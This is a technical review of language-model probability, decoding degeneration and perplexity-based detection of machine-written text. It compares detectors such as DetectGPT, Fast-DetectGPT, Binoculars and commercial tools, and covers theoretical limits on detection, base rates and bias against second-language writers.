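By contrast, it is unremarkable for a text to belong to the typical set, even though the set is a tiny part of all possible text. Mudireddy and colleagues prove that the set's share of all grammatical strings shrinks exponentially with length, assuming that the model's entropy per token stays below its maximum by at least some fixed amount. If a model's entropy is 3 bits per token and a source choosing evenly among all grammatical texts would have 4 bits, the typical set at 200 tokens is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of all grammatical texts, but still contains about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ of them.

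### What the test depends on

Whether a text is typical depends on the model, prompt and decoding policy. Yang and colleagues followed one model through several stages of alignment tuning and measured its effective number of choices per token when writing stories. The number fell from 4.05 (2.02 bits per token) to 2.35 (1.23 bits) after training on example answers, then to 2.17 (1.12 bits) after training on preferences. A story averaging 2 bits per token could be ordinary output from the original model but far too surprising for the final one.

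Yang and colleagues found that the entropy also changes within a text, usually declining as the model writes. When they replaced the start of an output with random tokens, the entropy rose sharply and then fell again. An investigator who does not know the prompt may therefore calculate both the wrong entropy and the wrong surprisal for the opening of a text.

*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) uses a stronger form of the result, called "log-likelihood concentration". It treats a sample's average surprisal as close to the average entropy over all the outputs that a prompt could produce. This approximation is useful when the outputs are alike, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Suppose that, for some prompt, a model outputs a memorized psalm half the time, at almost zero bits per token, and otherwise generates an equally long new story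 at 3 bits per token. The average over all outputs is about 1.5 bits per token, but no single output is close to that. Each output's average surprisal does match the entropy along its own text, as Mudireddy and colleagues prove.

A text can have normal average surprisal and still be impossible under a given decoding policy. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (Sasse, Barham and colleagues, 2023) defines a text's recoverability as the share of its tokens that a given policy could have chosen. Human writers regularly use words outside a model's 40 or 50 most probable tokens. A single token outside the top 40 proves that top-k sampling with k = 40 did not produce the text from that model and prompt, even if all the other tokens are ordinary. Mudireddy and colleagues had to work around this problem when they scored outside texts. If the actual next token was not among Llama's top 100, they put it in place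 of the least probable of those 100, although the policy could never have chosen it.

A long text must be typical to be an ordinary sample, but being typical isn't enough. Ninety heads followed by ten tails has exactly the right average surprisal for the biased coin, yet anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin had changed near the end. A page that is half repetition and half gibberish could likewise match a model's entropy on average. A human writer or a second model could also produce text that is typical for the first model. Mudireddy and colleagues leave open how much the typical sets of different models overlap.

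Average surprisal is only one of many properties an investigator could test, and it can miss obvious irregularities. Assuming Caputo's ballot draws were fair, every sequence of 41 results had a surprisal of 1 bit per draw, including the one with 40 Democratic wins. All of these sequences are typical, so testing average surprisal could not have detected rigging, but counting the Democratic wins would.

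### Early searches for the most probable text

Until about 2020, many researchers assumed that decoding should find the most probable output. They usually used beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step, but the results were often poor.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested this on GPT-2 Large. They gave the model the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

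| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

In one example, beam search continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university until it reached the length limit. Sampling from the full distribution avoided loops but produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, as a compromise, and the text it produced came closest to human writing in perplexity.

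The table also shows how much the decoding policy affects whether machine text is "too predictable". Human text was less predictable to GPT-2 than the model's beam-search output, but more predictable than text sampled from its full distribution.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search guaranteed to find a machine translation model's most probable output. Adding a token cannot raise a text's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences tested, the most probable German translation was empty.

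Beam search had hidden this problem because it often failed to find the most probable output. When it kept ten partial translations at a time, it missed that output for 57.7% of the sentences. Yet it scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 2.1 for exact search.

An empty translation can be the most probable output because it needs only one token, the end marker, while the probability of a real translation is the product of many token probabilities. Suppose the end marker has a one in 10,000 chance of coming first, and each token in a good 20-token translation has a probability of one half. The good translation then has a probability of about one in a million, so the empty one is about 100 times as probable. Yet sampling from the model would produce an empty translation only about once in 10,000 attempts.

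### Why probability and quality diverge

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they thought was inherently biased toward short translations. When they required a minimum length, the most probable translations were still too short, which supports their view. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the rule of choosing the most probable output. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. For sentences similar to the training data, these covered only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the languages. The most probable translation accounts for a tiny share of the total, so its flaws reveal little about the other translations. Samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word use, while beam search output diverged from them.

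This explains why the most probable text can be unrepresentative, but not why it should be bad, since a sequence of coin flips that all land heads is just as unrepresentative and has nothing wrong with it.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's Not Dead Yet*, show that the most probable output of even a perfectly trained model can be bad if the training data contains a little noise. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ways to write the abstract of a scientific paper, but one training example in a billion is one of ten fixed pieces of junk. Each piece of junk then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, while each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A model that learned this distribution exactly would almost always write a good abstract, yet its ten most probable outputs would all be junk.

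With a different kind of noise, the most probable text is the best one. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample has about ten errors, but the most probable stories have none. This is the biased coin again, with correct words as heads, so an error-free story appears about 2.7 times in 100,000. (Yoshida and colleagues give the figure as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.)

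Experiments with LLaMA-7B support the noise explanation. Without alignment tuning, the model's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two tuned versions, whose additional training data always contained full answers, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Open-ended prompts were the most likely to produce empty responses, as expected if probability spreads over many good answers but stays concentrated on a few junk outputs.

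Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, their translation model's most probable output overall was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. Its most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Fixed-length outputs were almost always good if the length allowed a complete sentence, but the search was too slow to go beyond 12 tokens. In the thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) argues that the point about noise applies to any model that represents a distribution over text.

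Repetitive loops may have a separate cause. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes GPT-2 more likely to repeat it again. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace loops to repetition in the training data. They found a strong correlation between the two, and they greatly decreased looping by reducing models' attention to repeated words during training. Neither finding explains the nonsense in text sampled from the full distribution, which comes from low-probability tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, attribute part of this nonsense to limits on the distributions a network can represent, which leave some probability on tokens that should have none. They prove that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can remove all such tokens.

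Holtzman and colleagues also suggest a reason unrelated to errors in models. People avoid stating the obvious, so good writing is not the most predictable writing. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) turn this into the testable hypothesis that text seems human when its surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language. They collected human ratings of stories and summaries, some written by people and others generated with several decoding policies. Texts within one standard deviation of the model's entropy received significantly higher ratings than those outside that range. Most of the badly rated texts had too little surprisal, so the evidence against overly predictable text is stronger than the evidence against overly surprising text.

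Typical text can still be bad, because a model's typical set contains whatever the model usually generates. Some of the long Llama samples that fit the theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues were ungrammatical and repetitive.

Alignment tuning complicates the relationship further. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, consider models trained to produce answers that get a high reward, a score that predicts human preferences. Let p be the model before tuning, q the ideal tuned model, r the reward and β a constant that limits how far tuning moves the model. For every answer y:

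log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β + constant

By the equipartition property, the average of log q(y) over a large collection of answers sampled from q is almost certainly close to a fixed number. The average of log p(y) + r(y)/β is therefore nearly fixed too, so a collection with a higher average reward has a lower average log-probability under the original model, p.

Tan and colleagues tested this on a tuned version of Llama 2 7B with 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Single answers that were more probable under the original model tended to get higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.38 between log-probability and reward. Across collections of answers, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93, so decoding settings that produced more probable answers on average tended to get lower rewards. The 50,000 collections were all resampled from the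 answers generated with those 25 settings, so they amount to far fewer than 50,000 independent observations.

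## How perplexity-based detectors score a text

A perplexity-based detector measures how predictable a text is to a scoring model, usually a small open one. The scoring model substitutes for whatever model may have written the text, because the person checking it rarely knows which model, prompt and decoding settings could have produced it. Researchers call these detectors "zero-shot" because they require no training on labeled examples of human and machine writing.

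Studies usually rate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Why machine text tends to be predictable

In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the usual explanation. A language model learns from many people's writing, so it favors the words that people in general would use next, while an individual writer chooses words to express a particular meaning. Different models learn from similar text, so words that are probable under one tend to be probable under another.

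The decoding method can strengthen or reverse the tendency of model text to be more predictable than human writing. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, human writing was less predictable to GPT-2 than the model's own top-k samples, but more predictable than samples from its full distribution. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared human news articles with articles by five open models. A detector that used only average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.83 under full sampling, 0.87 under top-k sampling and 0.92 under top-p sampling.

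Alignment tuning can affect a text's expected surprisal in two opposing ways. Expected surprisal under the scoring model equals the entropy of the text's source plus a penalty for the mismatch between the source and the scoring model. Tuning lowers the entropy. In the stories Yang and colleagues measured, most of this drop came from training on example answers, while preference training, which rewards the answers people like, added little. But preference training can increase the mismatch by teaching a model a style that is rare in the scoring model's training data.

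Language-model text can score as more or less predictable than human writing, depending on which model wrote it. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored texts with Falcon-7B, an open model. Output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was more predictable than human writing in 78% of comparisons, while output from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was more predictable in 3%.

### Raw perplexity

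The simplest detector flags a text if its perplexity, 2^(S/T) for T tokens with a total surprisal of S bits, is below a threshold.

In *Detecting the Machine* (March 2026), Baidya, Baidya and Chawla tested this on two collections of answers to questions. Each paired human answers with machine answers of similar length, from ChatGPT in one collection and Mistral-7B in the other. Across five small scoring models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, the AUROC ranged from 0.891 to 0.931, and the median perplexity of the machine answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human answers. With the smallest GPT-2, for example, the medians were 11.4 for ChatGPT and 44.3 for people, a gap of about 2 bits per token.

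Those conditions suited the detector. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and chatbots answer such questions in a uniform style. Baidya and colleagues also ran Mistral at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, both of which make output more predictable. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for testing detectors, raw log-probability did no better than guessing on news articles. Its AUROC averaged about 0.48 across generators that included ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B.

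Raw perplexity is a flawed measure partly because it depends on the subject as well as the writer. Suppose a user prompts a chatbot for a story about a capybara who works as an astrophysicist. The prompt makes "capybara" a likely word for the chatbot to use, but the detector scores the story without the prompt. If the word's probability is one half with the prompt and one in 65,536 without it, its surprisal rises from 1 bit to 16. Ten such words would add 150 bits to a 200-token story and multiply its perplexity by about 1.7. Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues, who created the detector Binoculars in 2024, named this the capybara problem.

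### DetectGPT: comparison with altered versions

Mitchell and colleagues proposed judging a text against slightly altered versions of itself. An odd subject makes the altered versions improbable too, so much of its effect cancels out. Their detector, DetectGPT, works as follows:

1. A program hides random two-word stretches until it has covered 15% of the text.
2. A second model, T5, fills the gaps with plausible words.
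3. The program repeats this about 100 times and calculates the surprisal of every version under the scoring model.
4. The score is the average surprisal of the altered versions minus the surprisal of the original:

d = average S(altered versions) − S(original)

DetectGPT calculates d, the average rise in a text's surprisal when some of its words are replaced. In practice, it divides d by the standard deviation of the altered versions' scores. If a model wrote the text, it probably chose words to which it assigns high probability, so replacing them usually raises the surprisal and d is large. Replacing a person's words may raise or lower the surprisal, so d tends to be nearer zero. In detecting news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

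In that test, the model that wrote the articles also scored them. DetectGPT did worse when Mitchell and colleagues used a different scoring model, as is normal with a commercial chatbot. Bao and colleagues later used GPT-Neo to score news, stories and biomedical answers. DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.62 for GPT-4, compared with 0.94 and 0.82 for raw log-probability. DetectGPT is also slow because it scores a hundred altered versions of every text.

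### Fast-DetectGPT: a standardized score

Bao and colleagues removed the need to rewrite the text. At each position, the scoring model has already calculated probabilities for every token that could have come next. Fast-DetectGPT uses these to find the surprisal one would expect if a model had chosen each token, given the words actually before it. Let H be the total expected surprisal and σ its standard deviation. The score is:

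z = (H − S) / σ

When the detector uses only one model, H is the sum of the entropies along the text. The detector then compares surprisal with entropy, two quantities that converge in long samples under the equipartition property.

Suppose a person writes a routine safety notice and a chatbot writes the capybara story, each 200 tokens long. The notice averages 2 bits of surprisal per token and the story averages 3. The scoring model's entropy averages 1.9 bits along the notice and 3.5 bits along the story, because an odd story has many plausible continuations. If surprisal has a standard deviation of 2.5 bits at each position, σ is 2.5 × √200, or about 35.4 bits.

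| | Safety notice (human) | Capybara story (machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal, S | 400 bits | 600 bits |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 |
| Expected surprisal, H | 380 bits | 700 bits |
| Standardized score, z | −0.6 | 2.8 |

Raw perplexity makes the person's notice look more machine-like than the story. The standardized score ranks the two texts correctly because the story is more predictable than expected given its context.

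Bao and colleagues report that machine texts typically score about 3 and human texts about 0. When a model scores text sampled from its own full distribution, the expected score is exactly zero. The positive machine scores must therefore come from something that shifts the output toward probable tokens, such as top-k sampling, a low temperature or tuning, or from a difference between the models involved.

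Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.99 on text from five open models, compared with 0.96 for DetectGPT. It finished in 4 minutes a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours. With GPT-Neo as the scoring model, its average AUROC was 0.96 on text from ChatGPT and 0.91 on text from GPT-4. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human-written stories, it flagged 87% of ChatGPT's stories.

### Binoculars: a ratio between two models

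With a single model, Fast-DetectGPT's expected surprisal describes what would happen if the scoring model itself had written the text. The real author is usually a different model, whose choices will be somewhat more surprising. Binoculars therefore uses two similar models to estimate how surprising one machine's choices are to another. At each position, it averages the surprisals that one model gives to all possible tokens, weighted by the other model's probabilities. Summing these averages gives a total cross-entropy, X. The score is:

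B = S / X

Hans and colleagues describe the Binoculars score, B, as the ratio of log-perplexity to log-cross-perplexity. A low value suggests that a machine wrote the text. If X is 400 bits for the safety notice and 720 bits for the capybara story, B is 1.00 for the notice and 0.83 for the story. Fast-DetectGPT can also use two models, one to supply the alternative tokens and one to score them. The main remaining difference is therefore that Binoculars divides, while Fast-DetectGPT subtracts and standardizes.

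Neither method completely solves the capybara problem. When "capybara" first appears, it may add 16 bits to S at a point where the models' predictions gave an expected value of only 6. The correction works better for the words that follow, because the strange context is then part of the models' input.

### Results on newer models

These detectors date from 2023 and early 2024, and they perform much less consistently on newer text. Tang and colleagues tested them in November 2026 on three collections of unedited English text, named GEN, DetectRL-X and HART. GEN includes text from eight generators, including the two GPT-OSS models, and HART includes essays and scientific papers. The table gives each detector's AUROC and then its recall, which is the share of machine texts it caught while flagging at most 5% of human ones.

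| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 0.43 / 8.7% | 0.56 / 8.7% | 0.76 / 15.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (two models) | 0.47 / 26.5% | 0.69 / 15.7% | 0.91 / 84.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.46 / 23.8% | 0.68 / 9.2% | 0.91 / 85.8% |
| CPD | 0.94 / 80.3% | 0.92 / 65.6% | 0.98 / 93.0% |

The last row is Tang and colleagues' own detector, Context Perturbation Discrepancy. It calculates each token's probability twice, once given all preceding text and once given only the preceding token. The difference is the gain from the earlier context. The detector subtracts the gain expected at that position under the scoring model, adds up the results and standardizes the total. On GEN, comparing surprisal with entropy in the full context gave an AUROC of 0.42, but adding the one-token comparison raised it to 0.95. The method depends heavily on the scoring model. Replacing Falcon-7B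 with its instruction-tuned version cut the full detector's AUROC on GEN from 0.94 to 0.80.

The table also shows why AUROC can mislead. Binoculars had a lower AUROC on GEN than on DetectRL-X, but at the 5% limit it caught more than twice the share of machine texts on GEN. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all human writers, but a school or publisher can use only the strictest ones.

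Suppose a detector scores 10% of human texts as more machine-like than every machine text, and the other 90% as less machine-like than every machine text. Its AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold that flags fewer than 10% of human texts detects no machine texts. Another detector might rank 80% of machine texts above every human text and scatter the other 20% randomly among the human texts. Its AUROC is also 0.90, and it can detect 80% of machine texts with no false positives.

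An AUROC far below 0.5 can mean that a detector's score was read backwards. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, October 2026) reported that Binoculars classified only 50.3% of texts correctly and had an AUROC of 0.217. That AUROC means that in 78% of pairs of one human and one machine text, the human text was ranked as more machine-like. Most of the machine text came from Bloomz, an older open model, and the genres were how-to guides, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts, scientific abstracts and peer reviews. A low Binoculars score indicates machine text, so reading a high score that way would produce this result even if the detector worked fairly well. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.783.

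Creanga and Dinu do not state which direction they used. In a sample of 200 texts, they found that the machine writing had a lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the human writing (30.2 compared with 40.0), as one would expect if they had the direction backward. Real inversions also happen, as with GPT-OSS-20B, so the 0.217 is weak evidence that Binoculars fails on this text. Their threshold was useless whichever direction they used, since its accuracy was 50.3%.

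Peer reviews offer a direct test of the missing prompt, because anyone who asks a chatbot for a review normally gives it the manuscript. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, generated reviews with two sets of models. The easier set came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The harder one came from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with more varied prompts. They chose thresholds that flagged none of a separate group of human reviews from 2013 to 2015. These are the shares of fully machine-written reviews, requested with basic prompts, that each detector caught:

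| Detector | Easier set | Harder set | Harder set, with manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 97.8% | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 72.1% | 75.3% |
| Binoculars | 51.1% | 21.6% | 20.5% |

In the last column, the scoring models received the manuscript's abstract, introduction and conclusion before the review. This improved detection most for raw log-probability and not at all for Binoculars, as expected if the normalized scores already corrected for much of the missing context. The added context also made human writing about the same paper more predictable. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 9.5% of human reviews that a chatbot had only polished, up from 4.6% without the context.

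The drop between the first two columns could come from the newer models, the more varied prompts, or both, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

### Perplexity under shuffling

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, April 2026) returns to raw perplexity but measures it twice. GPT-Neo scores the text before and after the sentences within each paragraph are shuffled, or the words if the text is a single sentence. La Cava and Tagarelli expected shuffling to disrupt machine text more than human text, and found that the perplexity of machine text usually rises further and varies more afterward.

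The detector combines the two perplexities in five ways, including their sum, difference and ratio. For each combination, La Cava and Tagarelli fit one probability distribution to human texts and another to machine texts of the same genre. The detector checks which distribution makes the observed value more probable, then decides by a vote across the five results. This compares likelihoods, which a bare perplexity threshold does not do. The votes are far from independent, because all five come from the same two perplexities. The method is "zero-shot" only in a loose sense, because it needs labeled examples from each genre.

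La Cava and Tagarelli tested the shuffling method on RAID, a benchmark with 11 generators and eight genres, from poetry and recipes to news and scientific abstracts. On average, the method wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%, and Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 1.7% and missed 4.4%. The shuffling method did much worse than its average on abstracts, missing 15.3% of the machine-written ones. (La Cava and Tagarelli swap the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" in one passage, but their definitions just before it are the usual ones.)

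On news articles in 18 languages, it missed 8.7% of machine texts, compared with 58% for Fast-DetectGPT and 82% for Binoculars, which did well only in English. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of AI-written pages cited by search engines, points out that RAID's generators are comparatively old, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detectors work on text from current chatbots.

### Trained classifiers

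A trained classifier learns from labeled human and machine texts and can use any feature that separates them, such as punctuation, stock phrases or sentence rhythm. It works very well on text like its training examples. Baidya and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa, a language model designed for analyzing text, on the ChatGPT answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 on other answers from the same collection. On the Mistral answers, its AUROC was 0.974, but accuracy fell from 97% to 80%.

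A classifier based on a similar model, DeBERTa, did worse. Its AUROC on the Mistral answers was 0.876, which means it usually gave machine answers a higher machine probability than human ones. But it gave the human answers an average machine probability of 85%, and it classified only 57% of the human and Mistral answers correctly. Creanga and Dinu found a similar problem with a RoBERTa classifier that had a reported AUROC of 1.000 in every genre. At its standard threshold, it labeled 76.3% of human scientific abstracts as machine-written.

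Commercial detectors train on far larger collections. Pangram and GPTZero, two of the best known, sort texts into human, mixed and AI-written. On Saha and colleagues' harder set, Pangram labeled 97.0% of the reviews written from basic prompts as AI and GPTZero 96.0%, compared with 72.1% for Fast-DetectGPT. Pangram flagged no fully human reviews and GPTZero flagged 1%. The human reviews date from 2017 or earlier and are publicly available, so the companies may have trained on them, which would make the false-positive rates misleadingly low.

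Saha and colleagues also ran reviews from the easier set through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites machine text to evade detection. Raw log-probability, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars then detected none of the fully machine-written reviews. Pangram still labeled 44.6% of them as AI and 48.2% as mixed, and GPTZero labeled 86.7% as AI.

Other independent audits also found that the leading commercial detectors rarely flag purely human writing, but their results differ on how much machine text gets through. *Synthetic Sources?* found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts or on text from three recent models. A sample of 200 human texts can show only that the false-positive rate is probably below about 1.5%. In a much larger test, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly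 flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts. But Pangram also labeled AI-rewritten abstracts fully human at rates from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the rate depended strongly on which model version rewrote them.

The results also depend on what counts as machine text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for Pangram and 0.92 for GPTZero on academic abstracts. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, but after a chatbot lightly edited abstracts from those years, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Those flags are correct if any use of AI counts, but are false positives if only AI authorship does. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found low false-positive rates for both detectors' "AI" labels, but including "mixed" labels and low-confidence results raised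 GPTZero's rate about tenfold.

Error rates can be higher for less widely tested products and languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.AI, another commercial detector, flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles as AI-generated.

Even strong detectors disagree about individual texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles, counting GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI. Nearly all the disagreements were over articles that Pangram had labeled AI, 108 of which GPTZero classified as human. Nobody knew for certain who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

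## What a detector's flag shows about who wrote the text

Suppose a detector flags a student's essay and the teacher concludes that a chatbot wrote it. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The detector flags machine-written essays much more often than human-written ones.
2. Machine-written essays are common enough in the class that most flags are correct.
3. The detector's false-positive rate holds for people who write like this student.
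4. Nothing else about the text, such as stock phrasing or a long quotation, explains the flag.

### The smallest possible error

Even an ideal detector makes mistakes if people and machines sometimes write the same things. Schnell calculates the minimum error for a simplified case in which each text comes from either one human source or one AI source, and the two are equally likely. Let P_H(x) and P_A(x) be the probabilities that these sources produce the text x, and suppose the detector has the exact values of both.

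1. The best rule is to choose whichever source makes x more probable.
2. The rule is wrong when x came from the other source. Each source has a prior probability of one half, so x adds ½ × min(P_H(x), P_A(x)) to the total error.
3. Summing min(P_H(x), P_A(x)) over all possible texts gives the overlap between the two distributions. The total error is half of this overlap.
4. The total variation distance, TV, is one minus the overlap. Therefore:

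smallest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

If the two distributions are identical, the total variation distance (TV) between them is zero and no detector can do better than chance. TV is one only if no text could come from both sources. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability, so TV is always below one, though it may be very close.

As an example, suppose that a detector can distinguish only three kinds of essay:

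| Kind of essay | Share of human essays | Share of AI essays | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Plain | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Polished | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The overlap is 50%, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.5 and the lowest possible error rate is 25%. A detector can achieve this by flagging only the polished essays. It then catches 60% of AI essays and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. This gap equals TV and is the largest any detector can achieve.

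### Closer imitation and longer texts

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a related limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because more advanced models imitate human writing more closely. As evidence, they estimated the distance between human web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it shrank as the models grew.

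The estimate sorts all tokens into five groups and compares only the sequences of groups, which makes it feasible but hides most of the differences between texts. The true distances could therefore be much larger. The trend also may not apply to chatbots, because preference training can move their style away from ordinary human writing even as they become more capable.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the same limit but consider a detector that has more text to examine. For n independent samples from one source, the distance between the human and machine distributions is roughly 1 − e^(−nC) when n is large, where C, the Chernoff information, measures how different the sources are. If C is above zero, the distance approaches one as n grows. In their formula, the number of samples needed grows as 1/δ², where δ is the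 distance for a single sample, so halving δ quadruples the number needed.

Suppose machine and human text differ only in one feature, which appears in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 and the best detector is wrong 45% of the time. With 100 independent sentences, a detector that checks whether more than half have the feature is wrong about 16% of the time. With 500, it is wrong about 1% of the time.

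The two results are compatible, as Schnell points out. Sadasivan and colleagues consider what happens as the distributions of human and machine text move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues consider how much additional text helps detection if some difference remains. Someone investigating a social media account may have a thousand posts, but a teacher usually has one essay. Its sentences share a subject and an author, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection requires more sentences when they depend on one another.

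More text can also make a mistake more likely. If a student naturally uses the feature in 55% of sentences, a detector that reads 500 of them will almost certainly flag them as machine-written.

### How many flags are correct

Schnell gives an example of a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. The share of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate:

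| In 10,000 essays | 1% machine-written | 50% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 4,750 |
| False flags | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 95% |

The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, in both columns. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a machine wrote a given essay are 1 to 99 before the test and 19 to 99 after a flag.

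A very low false-positive rate largely solves this problem. In the audit described earlier, Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts. Suppose it did equally well on student essays and caught 60 of the 100 machine-written ones in the first column. It would also wrongly flag about two human-written essays, so about 97% of its flags would be correct. The teacher would still need to know whether a rate measured on scientific abstracts applies to this student.

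The base rate is often unknown too, and researchers may use a detector to estimate it. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* did this with GPTZero. Such estimates are sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. Schnell's detector would flag 5% of essays if none were machine-written and 5.9% if 1% were. If its false-positive rate were actually 6%, a school that assumed 5% and received no machine-written essays would conclude that about 1% were machine-written.

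### What "98% AI-generated" may mean

Schnell warns that the percentage many detectors display may be a rescaled model score, a rank within some reference collection, a measure of similarity or the share of sentences that look machine-written. Readers naturally take it as the probability that a machine wrote the text, so they may misread it.

Even if a detector's percentage is a probability, it depends on the base rate of machine-written text. Suppose a company calibrated its detector on a collection that was half human and half machine text. A result of 98% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. In a class where 1% of essays are machine-written, an essay with the same result has only about a 33% chance of being machine-written.

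Plagramme, a commercial detector, gives a separate probability for each sentence. In *Different Time, Different Language*, a test of detectors on Czech writing, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) averaged these probabilities to score each document. An average of 60% could mean that every sentence scored 60%, or that six sentences in ten scored 100% and the rest scored zero. Either way, 60% is not necessarily the probability that a machine wrote the document.

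### Second-language writers

A detector's false-positive rate depends on whose writing the testers used. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to the published figures, which Schnell reports, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays but only about 5% of the American ones.

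If a detector catches 95% of machine-written texts but also flags 61.3% of a group's own writing, it is only about 1.55 times as likely to flag a machine-written text as one the group wrote (the likelihood ratio). If half of the group's essays were machine-written, a flag would raise the probability that an essay was machine-written from 50% to 61%.

Using several detectors would not have solved the problem. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged an average of no more than about three. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others, which suggests that many of the detectors relied on the same feature.

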